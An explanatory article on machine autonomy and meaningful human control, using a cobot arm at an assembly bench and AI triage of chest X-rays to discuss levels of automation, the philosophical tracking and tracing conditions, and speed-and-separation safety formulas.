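# Machine autonomy and meaningful human control in collaborative robots and AI decision support

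## What are cobots and AI decision support, and what kinds of control do people have over them?

A collaborative robot, or cobot, works in a space it shares with people, without a fence between them. AI decision support is software that selects, ranks, summarises or recommends, while a person formally makes the decision. The two share little technology, but both have some machine autonomy, meaning that they select and carry out actions without human input at the time. Much of their usefulness comes from this autonomy, but it also raises the question of what the people working with them can still control.

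Cobots made up 10.5% of the industrial robots that factories installed worldwide in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *How robots work alongside humans*. In a 2024 survey of European working conditions, 10% of respondents in industry reported using one, according to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work. The term is used loosely. EU-OSHA defines a cobot as a robot that does a previously defined task together with an operator, at the same time and in the same space, but a large share of the cobots now in use do not work that way. Packaging News' *What's in a name* points out that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the international safety standard for robot installations, avoids the term "collaborative robot" and applies the adjective only to the application. Whether an arm is safe to work beside depends on its application, since an arm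 that is harmless when sorting foam chips would be dangerous with a blade in its gripper.

### An arm at a bench and a list of X-rays

A robot arm might set parts down on an assembly bench for a worker to pick up and fit. A laser scanner or depth camera tracks her distance from the arm. The arm slows as her hand approaches, stops if she comes closer than a fixed minimum, and resumes when she draws back. It does all this without her approval because her hand would reach the arm before she could respond to a request.

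The second case is a Singapore hospital where radiologists reported 145,063 chest X-rays in a year, normally in order of arrival. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested using software to order X-rays by urgency instead. The software checked each image for ten findings and assigned it to one of four levels. Air around a lung (pneumothorax) made an image critical, an enlarged heart made it urgent, and a calcification made it non-urgent. An image with none of the ten findings counted as normal. Eight radiologists read 1,054 X-rays in the software's order and finalised every report themselves.

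People and robots can share work to different degrees, the loosest being coexistence, in which they share a space but no task. EU-OSHA gives the example of a worker passing a mail robot in a hallway. In cooperation, they share a goal but do independent tasks, like the arm and the worker at the bench. In collaboration, they divide one task between them from moment to moment, as when they lift and position a heavy object together. EU-OSHA adds a further form from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association. In this form, called responsive collaboration, the robot adjusts to a person's movements in real time, for instance by changing its path. The Federation's *What are cobots?* defines "coexistence" differently, as work in separate workspaces without a fence between them, so comparing figures on how common each form is requires knowing which definitions they use.

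Adaptation is useful because the simpler safety method, stopping the robot, wastes time. Under what EU-OSHA calls monitored standstill, the robot stops whenever someone enters the shared space and waits until they leave. An arm that adjusts its speed to its distance from the person can keep working alongside them. Cobots need an advantage like this because they carry less, have a shorter reach and move more slowly than conventional industrial robots. A more responsive robot can also save workers from having to fit their movements to its own. The International Federation of Robotics (2020) gives the example of a gripper that changes its angle to match the angle at which a worker presents a part.

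The same paper rated such applications the most technically challenging, and expected few of them soon in most manufacturing, which depends on precision and repeatability. A robot that adjusts to a person is no longer completely predictable. EU-OSHA advises that a robot's movements should be visible, predictable and logical to the operator, partly to avoid contact and partly to spare her stress and a loss of control. This advice conflicts with making the robot follow the worker more closely, which may make its next movement harder for her to predict.

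### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single rating of autonomy would hide most of the differences between the robot arm and the reading list.

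| Stage | Arm near a hand | X-ray reading list |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors measure the distance to the worker | Software takes in each image |
| Analysing it | The controller compares the distance with the safe minimum | Software looks for ten findings and assigns an urgency level |
| Choosing | The controller selects a speed, or a stop | The radiologist decides what the image shows |
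| Acting | The motors slow the arm | The radiologist finalises the report |

Within each stage, the level of automation runs from fully manual to fully automatic. The best-known scale, which goes back to Sheridan and Verplank, has ten steps. At step 1, the computer offers no help. At step 4 it suggests one option, at step 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From step 7 upwards it acts first and at most informs the person afterwards, and at step 10 it ignores the person. The slowing arm ranks high on the scale at all four stages. The reading list is highly automated at the first two stages, after which a person takes over.

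Hospitals can automate the early stages thoroughly without automating the diagnosis. In the emergency department studied in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, every relevant CT scan goes automatically to software that looks for bleeding in the skull and sends an alert to the radiologist's workstation if it suspects a bleed. The US Food and Drug Administration's order *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) defines a class of device by this division of labour. Such software notifies clinicians that an urgent image is waiting, but it may not mark a spot on the image or remove a case from the queue, and the usual workflow remains the default for every patient.

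Even so, the FDA lists among the risks that an alert for one patient may delay the review of other patients' images. The software can therefore affect when someone is diagnosed, even though it doesn't make the diagnosis. How many of the four stages it covers depends on which decision is being considered. It stops after analysis in deciding what is wrong with a patient, but it goes through all four stages, much as the arm does, in deciding whose images should be read next.

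The Singapore system also extended partly into the third stage. Alongside the reordered list, it showed each suspected finding with a heat map and a probability, and the radiologist accepted or rejected the finding before the text entered the report. The radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added one that the software had missed in 3.1%. These figures suggest that they did not simply approve the software's output, but we can't tell whether the removals were right, because the study measured speed and not accuracy. The software set the order of the list, and nearly all of the radiologists' input concerned the content of the reports.

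### Four things that people call control

When a hospital or factory promises that people "stay in control", it may mean any of several things. One is the authority to decide, which means that a person's decision counts by rule or by role, as a radiologist's does over a report. Another is the practical ability to intervene, which takes information, time and some means of changing what the machine does. Having the authority does not guarantee having this ability. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 studies, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators tend to become less aware of the situation and less able to take over as machines become more autonomous.

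Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Psychologists sometimes measure it by asking people about it. They also measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the interval between one's own voluntary act and its result (a key press and a tone, say) as shorter than it is. Two of the experiments that Glawe and colleagues review found a weaker sense of agency when people did a task with a robot than when they did it alone.

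Human autonomy is a broader concept, meaning a person's capacity to act on choices and values they endorse as their own. It does not require independence. Someone who works for a trusted employer with clear demands can have it, provided the employer recognises and shares the goals the employee cares about. Autonomy does, however, require options worth having. The HRI Value Compass, a catalogue of values for robot design, includes this condition in its entry on "Agency", which also distinguishes guidance from coercion. In the research it collects, people accepted a robot that repeats a reminder to take medicine but rejected one that physically restrains a person, even to help. According to Glawe and colleagues, no empirical test has yet shown whether someone must feel in control of an action to endorse it as their own.

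Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated 11,000 days of X-ray reading with data from a Hamburg university hospital. When software ordered the list by urgency, the average wait for a report on a pneumothorax fell from 80.1 minutes to 35.6. But the longest wait rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, nearly 20 hours, because the software missed some cases and sent them to the end of the list.

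A radiologist on shift while one of those patients waits has full authority over the diagnosis. Her system may let her open that patient's image out of order in seconds, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to, so she has almost no practical ability to intervene. She may still feel fully in control, because she accepts and rejects findings all day. If she believes that the sickest patients should come first, she is also working against her own values without knowing it.

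At the assembly bench, by contrast, the worker has no authority over the arm's slowing and cannot veto it, but she can stop the arm with a single action, as EU-OSHA requires. The slowing might strengthen or weaken her sense of agency, since an arm that gives way to a worker's hand could feel responsive to one person and intrusive to another. Her autonomy may be intact if she understands the speed limit and would have chosen it herself.

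### Control beforehand and control during the action

If the worker cannot approve each change of speed, people must control the arm mostly through its settings. They set the maximum speed and the minimum distance in a risk assessment before work starts, and the controller then applies these limits continuously. In hand-guiding, by contrast, the operator controls the arm throughout its movement. She moves it with a joystick or buttons, and it stops as soon as she lets go.

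Decisions made beforehand also govern the reading list, and the Hamburg simulation gives some idea of how much they matter. Two experienced radiologists ranked the findings by urgency. Baltruschat and colleagues then compared two thresholds for raising an alert. With the first, the software gave few false alarms but missed 18% of pneumothoraces; the second reduced misses to 5% but produced many more false alarms. Although it missed fewer cases, the second threshold lengthened the longest pneumothorax wait further, to 1,293 minutes, probably because an overlooked case now stood behind more false alarms.

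A simpler rule worked better, moving any image that had waited beyond a preset time to the front of the queue regardless of how the software had classified it. Combined with the first threshold, this rule cut the longest wait to 979 minutes, while the average rose only from 35.6 to 38.5 minutes. The longest wait was still worse than the 890 minutes when images were read in order of arrival, and these results come from a simulation with a virtual radiologist. But the rule is a clear example of how people can control a machine's errors without having to spot them.

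Control exercised in advance has two weaknesses. It covers only what somebody foresaw, whereas a person who is present can respond to the unexpected, given time and attention. It also usually lies with the engineer who assesses the risks or the department that picks the threshold, rather than with the worker at the bench or the radiologist on shift. Whether control in advance amounts to meaningful human control depends on two conditions that philosophers call tracking and tracing. Roughly, tracking means that the machine responds to the relevant human reasons, and tracing means that some person can answer for what it does.

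Giving a machine more autonomy sometimes, but not always, leaves people with less. EU-OSHA's survey data associate cobots with more intense work, more surveillance, more working alone and less autonomy, though these data can't show whether the cause is the cobots or the kind of workplace that buys them. A study by Nikolova and colleagues, reviewed by Glawe and colleagues, found that robotisation lowered workers' autonomy where the work was repetitive and monotonous, and raised it where the work also involved social tasks or computers. In another study in the same review, people who had worked with cobots associated help given only when needed with more autonomy than either constant help or none. The philosopher Paul Formosa argues that, in principle, a robot can strengthen people's skills and let them pursue more valuable ends, if they use it appropriately.

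Removing a choice can therefore be a loss or a relief, depending on whether the person wanted it and what they get to do instead. Few people would miss having to decide, forty times an hour, how fast a robot arm should move past their fingers. In the Singapore study, the median time to report a normal X-ray fell from two minutes to twelve seconds. Part of that saving may reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence should outweigh it. If the saving is sound, the hospital decides whether radiologists get more time for difficult images or more images to read.

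## When is human control over a machine meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began circulating papers arguing that international law should require such control over each attack. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), governments took up the phrase partly because it was ambiguous enough for states with opposed positions to use. It also let them stop arguing about which weapons count as autonomous and discuss what people should still control.

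One worry behind the phrase "meaningful human control" was the responsibility gap. If an autonomous weapon misreads a scene and kills civilians, the commander can say that nobody could have predicted the error, the programmer can say that she never chose the target, and the manufacturer can say that it could not test the weapon on every possible battlefield. If all these excuses are sound, nobody can fairly be blamed for an act that would have been a war crime if a soldier had done it. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist, but the same worry also applies to a robot arm that injures a worker.

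Adding a person to the process doesn't necessarily give that person meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention an operator whose whole task is to push a button when a light comes on. She takes part in the process but has neither the information nor the options to change what happens. They draw on the philosophy of free will to work out what else control requires.

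### Tracking

One account of meaningful human control builds on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. On this theory, the process that leads to an action has to respond to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to go outside and help an injured stranger, and still be unable to. The process also has to be the person's own, which excludes cases such as brainwashing. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made that process their own and is responsible for the result.

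Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act. The machine needs no moral understanding, but people and machine together have to respond to reasons (tracking), and some person has to own the result (tracing). Battaglia (2026) argues in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* that only persons can satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions, because only they can recognise one another as answerable and give reasons for what they do. Her argument is compatible with the extension, which leaves responsibility with people, but it rules out closing a responsibility gap by blaming the robot.

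The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On his account, a true belief counts as knowledge only if it depends on the fact, so that the person would hold the belief if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference between being right and tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It was tracking the snow, and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

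For the sensor on a cobot, let P be "a hand is closer than the minimum distance". The sensor tracks P if two things hold:

- If P were false, the sensor would not register a hand there.
- If P were true, the sensor would register one.

Both must hold in the cell's real working conditions, such as when a worker wears gloves, the light is poor, or a part half hides a hand. No sensor is reliable every time, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough.

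To meet this condition, the machine must respond to the relevant people's moral reasons as well as to facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls responding to facts world-tracking and responding to moral reasons reason-tracking. The distinction is useful because a machine can do one without the other. For example, a robot arm might measure the distance to a hand perfectly and still move a blade past it at a speed that somebody chose for foam chips.

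Whether a machine tracks something can also depend on what people know about the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that nobody has told.

### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes. We still hold him responsible because, when sober, he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Philosophers say that his responsibility traces back to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person at two moments to the many people who design, install and use a machine.

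Their tracing condition requires at least one person among them to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the machine can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

The same person needs to meet both demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The necessary knowledge and acceptance both exist within the organisation, but nobody has both, which leaves a responsibility gap.

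### Three people and one arm

In the earlier example, an arm sets down parts at a bench for a worker to fit. The integrator, the engineer who installed the arm, set its maximum speed and its minimum distance from her. A manager set the production rate. We can find out whose reasons the arm tracks by asking what it would do if each person's reasons changed.

Suppose the worker's wrist starts to hurt and she wants the parts to come more slowly. The arm keeps the same pace, because it responds to where her hand is but not to her reason for wanting it to slow down. If the manager gets a larger order and raises the rate, the arm speeds up until it reaches the integrator's limit. If the integrator learns that the new parts have sharp edges, he can lower that limit, and the arm will stay within it whatever rate the manager sets. The settings therefore rank the integrator's view of safety above the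 manager's rate, and the manager's rate above the worker's comfort, even if nobody chose that ranking.

The integrator is the most likely to satisfy the tracing condition, since he knows the sensor's blind spots and how far the arm travels before it stops. But suppose he assumes that the manager checks whether each new part is safe to handle this way, while the manager accepts responsibility for the cell but believes that the sensor detects everything. They are then in the same position as the programmers and the commanders. Putting the manager's name on the risk assessment would not help unless somebody also taught him what the sensor misses. The worker may know things that neither man does, such as her habit of reaching behind the arm whenever a part jams. If neither of them asks her, the integrator's understanding is incomplete too.

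### Approval without control, and control without approval

A person who presses "approve" can fail both conditions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) describes software that scores job applicants from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in recorded interviews. Neither the employer nor the applicant receives an explanation of the score. A manager has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on the recommendations.

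Suppose this manager comes to care more about patience than about confidence. The scores and the decisions she signs stay the same, so the hiring does not track her reasons. It also does not trace to her, because she can't tell what the scores measure and may not regard the choices as hers. Someone else, perhaps a designer, might still satisfy both conditions, but then the control comes from that person and the manager's signature adds nothing to it. By contrast, the radiologists in the Singapore study often rejected the software's findings and so changed what the reports said.

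Conversely, a machine can be under meaningful control even when nobody intervenes. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that this could be true even of a weapon, if its commanders had followed NATO's targeting procedures before launching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require someone to be present or to act at the last moment. But they doubt that the procedures are enough, because requiring a commander to make the necessary judgments does not ensure that she can make them. She would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can follow the laws of war in that place, whether civilians may be there, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

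The cobot cell is far simpler than a battlefield. An arm that slows near a hand can satisfy both conditions without anyone touching a control, if its limits reflect the reasons that matter and the integrator understands the arm and accepts responsibility for it. People can also make the conditions easier to meet by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't deal safely with cyclists. In the cell, the equivalent might be filing down sharp edges or moving the bin so that nobody has to reach behind the arm.

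### Whose reasons count, and what is a reason?

The most obvious difficulty with the tracking condition is that it doesn't settle whose reasons the arm should follow when they conflict. The worker wants a slower arm because of her wrist, while the manager wants a faster one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this has to be decided case by case. An automated car, for instance, should follow traffic law and perhaps some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's peculiar reading of them. Two people could therefore agree on the definition and on every fact about the arm, yet disagree about whether it is under meaningful control, because only one of them thinks the worker's comfort should count.

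Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later refined this idea by sorting reasons by how close they are to the action. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains that proximal reasons concern how a system carries out a strategy and distal reasons concern why it has that strategy. A driver's intention to steer right is proximal, and her plan to get home safely is distal. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. For example, a robot arm that works at exactly the rate the manager set may be wearing out the experienced workers he hopes to keep. The scale helps describe such conflicts, but it does not determine which reason should take priority.

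The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) found a further problem in the word "reason", which can mean two things. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves someone to act, and it consists of what they believe and want. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Either can exist without the other. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. In the cell, the manager may want the arm to go faster because he believes the parts are harmless. If their edges are in fact sharp, there is a normative reason to slow it down, although nobody is moved by it yet.

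Veluwenkamp observed that several writers had understood tracking in terms of motivating reasons, such as a driver's intentions and plans. He argued that this was a mistake because the idea of tracking came from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons all the time, since she wants the drug and believes that it will bring relief. She lacks control under their theory because she can't act on the good, or normative, reasons to stop. If meaningful control is based on that theory, a machine under such control must respond to normative reasons.

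But this reading makes it harder to say who is responsible. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else. The danger to the worker's hand would then be a reason for her, the integrator and the manager alike. When the arm slows in response to that danger, it would be tracking a reason they all share, so we couldn't use tracking to decide which of them should answer for the arm. Veluwenkamp concluded that anyone who relies on tracking to assign responsibility has to reject these moral theories.

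He saw three possible responses to the objection. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to take a side in one of the main disputes in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but then they could no longer draw support from Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could use tracing alone to assign responsibility, which was the option he preferred. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* similarly argues that the objection works against any version of the account that rests responsibility only on tracking. The 2018 account includes both tracking and tracing, so it can answer the objection by giving them different roles.

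One of the 2018 paper's own examples shows a problem with this reply. A commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't obey the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. They accept that control does not guarantee good behaviour. If tracking concerns normative reasons, however, the weapon fails the condition and is not under meaningful control, even though the commander is obviously to blame. Someone can then be responsible for what a weapon does without having meaningful control over it, although the concept was meant to keep responsibility and control together.

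### Control, or only responsibility?

In the everyday sense, someone controls a machine if they can make it do what they want. A cobot can meet the two conditions even when the worker beside it lacks this power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system need not always track its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else, such as a designer or a legislator. One objection is that their account explains when somebody is answerable for a machine, not when anybody controls it.

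They reply that tracing not only identifies someone to blame after an accident but also requires people who are able and motivated to prevent it. For example, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let her do what an emergency may require, and the designers should make this check feasible. This is control in a fairly ordinary sense, though people exercise much of it in advance.

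The reply shows that someone has control, but not that the worker does. A cell could pass both tests while the worker has no authority over the arm's pace, little practical ability to change it and no feeling of controlling it. Asking who has control is therefore useful when a company says that its cobots are under meaningful human control.

### From conditions to design requirements

An engineer can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, designers and philosophers, tried to bridge the distance with four properties that a design team could work towards:

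- The system has an explicit domain of use, which covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. A cell might be approved for blunt parts only, even if the gripper can hold blades.
- People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. The worker should know when the arm can't detect her, for instance.
- Nobody bears more responsibility than they have authority, or has more authority than they have ability.
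- Clear links connect what the machine does with human decisions. People know that they are responsible when they make a decision, and others can find that decision afterwards.

The third property is the easiest to apply and probably the most useful. A worker who is responsible for avoiding collisions but may not change the speed has too little authority. If she may stop the arm but learns of a danger too late to do so, she has the authority but not the ability. The fourth property goes beyond the 2018 account, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires a record of decisions that others can inspect. In the cell, that could be a log of who changed the speed limit, when, and for which parts.

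Calvert's framework maps who and what can influence the machine. It puts the arm, the worker and any remote supervisor at the centre, with the manufacturer, the people who train users and the physical surroundings around them, and regulators and society further out. It also covers how control can improve over time. A worker may learn from experience how the arm behaves, which Calvert calls proximal updating, or someone further away may change the software or the training, which he calls distal updating. The framework would help a factory notice that nobody has a way to report a near miss to the integrator. The four properties are more helpful for judging whether the worker has enough authority.

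Both proposals are better developed on tracing than on tracking. Calvert says tracking is harder to capture because people have to define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral limits of a system's domain to remain blurred because people disagree about them and can't easily quantify them. The properties came from structured discussion, and Calvert's principles came from a literature review and consultation with experts. Neither process shows that a system designed in these ways will be safer or easier to control.

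George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure some of this. They had 24 people in a driving simulator overtake slower traffic with automated steering. In every automated trial, the steering failed without warning and the car headed for a motorcyclist, so the driver had to step in to avoid a crash. After each trial, the drivers rated statements derived from the four properties, such as whether the car had understood their intentions. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the automation pulled the wheel against each other.

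This suggests that engineers might detect one kind of tracking failure from force on a steering wheel, without interrupting the driver to ask. But all the drivers were students or researchers at one university, aged 23 to 36, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method. They also measured drivers' perceptions, and a driver could feel understood by a car that has not detected the motorcyclist. Because the study covered only drivers, it could not show whether an engineer or a regulator met the tracing condition.

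For a cobot, world-tracking is easier to test than reason-tracking. Engineers can place a dummy hand at many positions, in different gloves and light, and count how often the arm fails to slow. To test reason-tracking, someone would have to change a relevant reason, for example by switching to sharp parts, and record whether and how quickly the arm's settings are adjusted, which would test the factory as much as the robot.

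### One standard or several?

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue against a uniform rule for human control of weapons, such as requiring a person to approve every action, although one rule for all machines would be simpler. The Dutch government considered it enough for commanders to exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too permissive, because civilians may enter the area after the weapon has started searching. They find a ban on all autonomy too strict, because it would cover systems that shoot down incoming shells, which few people have objected to using. Constant supervision with a power of veto suits those defensive systems, but it could become a formality for faster, offensive weapons.

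They propose if-then rules that set the required level of human control based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, including whether it learns or searches an area for long periods. The levels range from a person selecting every target to a machine selecting and attacking targets without further human involvement. A person must choose the target unless states have agreed on an exception. At every level, human control must catch failures, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

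Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also keep the same two conditions in every context but vary how responsive a machine must be. A care robot, for example, should detect distress more readily than a robot in a shop. The two pairs disagree about control in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open that good preparation could be enough, even for a highly autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this only where the limits on space and time are so tight that each targeting decision still clearly belongs to a person.

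A factory could borrow the conditional form of their rules, but not their default of requiring a person to choose each action. That requirement is a precaution for attacks, but it would delay protection if a robot arm had to wait for approval before slowing down near someone's hand. A rule for the bench might let the arm act alone if the adjustment only slows or stops it, and the parts and layout are the ones the integrator assessed. If the parts change, or if the adjustment makes the arm faster or sends it along a new path, the rule could require someone who understands the cell to approve the new limits first.

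## How does a cobot adjust its motion in real time, and what can a person still decide?

A cobot recalculates its motion far more often than anyone beside it could notice. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built a controller for a six-jointed arm that completes a cycle every 2 milliseconds. Each cycle goes roughly like this:

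1. A stereo camera films the worker, and software locates 18 points on her body, such as her wrists and elbows. A radar sensor gives a second reading of her position.
2. For each pairing of a point on her body with a point on the arm, the controller calculates the distance between them and how fast each is moving towards the other.
3. From these figures it works out how fast the arm may move, or whether it should leave its planned path.
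4. It turns the answer into accelerations for the joints, within the limits of the motors, and starts again.

The calculation did not finish in time in 0.0004% of cycles, and in those cycles the arm repeated its previous command. When the controller calculates that no command would be safe, it brakes the arm as hard as the motors allow.

Nobody could approve these adjustments one by one. Even a person waiting with a finger on a button takes roughly a quarter of a second to press it after a light comes on, and the controller completes about 125 cycles in that time.

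### How much distance an arm needs

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm has to stay far enough from a person to stop before she could reach it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula for this distance, which is the sum of four parts:

person's travel + robot's travel during its reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances for intrusion and measurement error

The person's travel covers both the reaction time and the stopping time, because she may keep walking while the arm brakes. The intrusion allowance is how far part of her body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. The measurement allowances cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

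If the arm brakes at a constant rate, its average speed while stopping is half its initial speed. The formula then becomes:

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + ½vᵣTₛ + A

Here vₕ and vᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, Tᵣ is the reaction time, Tₛ is the stopping time and A is the sum of the allowances. Few cells measure the person's speed, so engineers assume one. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the machinery standard ISO 13855 sets this speed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand.

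Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards her at 0.5 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and the allowances come to 0.15 m. She covers 0.64 m before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.05 m before braking and 0.075 m while braking. With the allowances, the required separation is 0.915 m. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small arm, with the same speeds for the person and the arm.

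A slower arm may work closer. The table keeps the same braking rate and changes only the arm's speed.

| Arm's speed | Stopping time | Person's travel | Arm's travel | Allowances | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.12 m | 0.40 m | 0.15 m | 1.67 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.64 m | 0.125 m | 0.15 m | 0.915 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.40 m | 0.044 m | 0.15 m | 0.594 m |

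Slowing the arm from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s lets it work 32 cm closer to a person. Three quarters of that gain comes from the shorter distance the person can walk before the arm stops, because a slower arm stops sooner.

By the same formula, if the arm had to wait a quarter of a second for someone to approve slowing down, the required separation in the main example would grow from 0.915 m to 1.44 m, because the person and the arm would both keep moving during the wait. The quarter-second delay assumes that the approver has nothing else to do, but the worker at the bench is busy fitting parts.

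A controller uses the formula in reverse. It knows the distance d and needs the highest permitted speed, which, for a braking rate a, is:

v = √(vₕ² + (aTᵣ)² + 2a(d − A)) − aTᵣ − vₕ

With the figures above, an arm 0.75 m from the person may move at about 0.38 m/s. Within half a metre, the calculation uses the faster speed of a reaching hand, and the permitted speed falls to zero at 0.35 m. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells that use a simpler rule. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed when both are clear, slows in proportion to how far the person has crossed the warning field, and stops when she enters the protective field.

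Either rule suits a worker who occasionally walks up to collect a tray, but works poorly at the bench in the earlier example, where the worker picks up parts the arm has just put down and is seldom more than half a metre from it. EU-OSHA notes that under this method the worker and the arm can move at the same time but cannot work closely together.

### Slowing down, going around and looking ahead

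An arm that can only slow down or stop may get very little done. Parma and colleagues ran three controllers through 15,000 seconds of simulated pick-and-place work, using the same recorded movements of a person each time. The conventional controller could change the arm's speed but not its path, and it always assumed the person was approaching at 1.6 m/s. On average the arm moved at 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task.

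Their own controllers instead predicted the person's movement from her current speed and acceleration, with the acceleration held constant, and calculated how close she would come if the arm began an emergency stop. A hand that is slowing as it reaches for a part would therefore cause less of a reaction than one that is speeding up. Both controllers could also steer the arm off its path. The one that could do so freely completed 994 laps, but it reached only 63% of its target points and swung out into the worker's space. The one that had to stay within set bounds, and could also slow down, completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points.

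Most factories would probably choose the bounded controller, although the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of prediction from that of rerouting, since both changed together. The recorded person also couldn't react to the arm. A real worker might step back from an arm that changes course around her, get used to it, or stop trusting it. EU-OSHA advises that movements should be predictable, which favours slowing on a fixed path, because the worker then knows where the arm is going.

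*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a more cautious kind of prediction. Controllers calculate everywhere a person could get to before the arm has stopped, without guessing what the person is likely to do, and keep the arm out of that region. With continuous measurements of the person's position, the arm can keep working when the person is only about 20 cm away.

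### When contact is allowed

The other way to let people and robots work close together is power and force limiting, which allows the arm to move beside a person as long as any contact would stay below set limits on force and pressure. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that this also amounts to a speed limit, which depends on the arm's mass and shape and on how much force the person's exposed body part can take.

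The danger of contact depends partly on whether the person can move away. In quasi-static contact, the cobot clamps a body part, such as a hand against the bench, while in transient contact it pushes a body part that is free to move back, such as an upper arm. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and parts, and force limits matter most for contact with broad or padded surfaces. Switching to sharp parts can therefore make contact unsafe even if the cobot moves exactly as before.

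The limits also vary with the part of the body. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a robot that puts food into a person's mouth has a far lower limit on contact energy for the head than for the hand. (For the measured trials, the experimenters used a printed face with a hole for the mouth.)

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, combined the two methods. Their robot arm works at full speed while people are far away. When someone comes close, it keeps moving but slows to the highest speed at which contact with the nearest body part would stay within the limits. In experiments based on a screwing task, this cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They tested the system with few people on few tasks, and they present it as a feasibility study that has not been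 certified.

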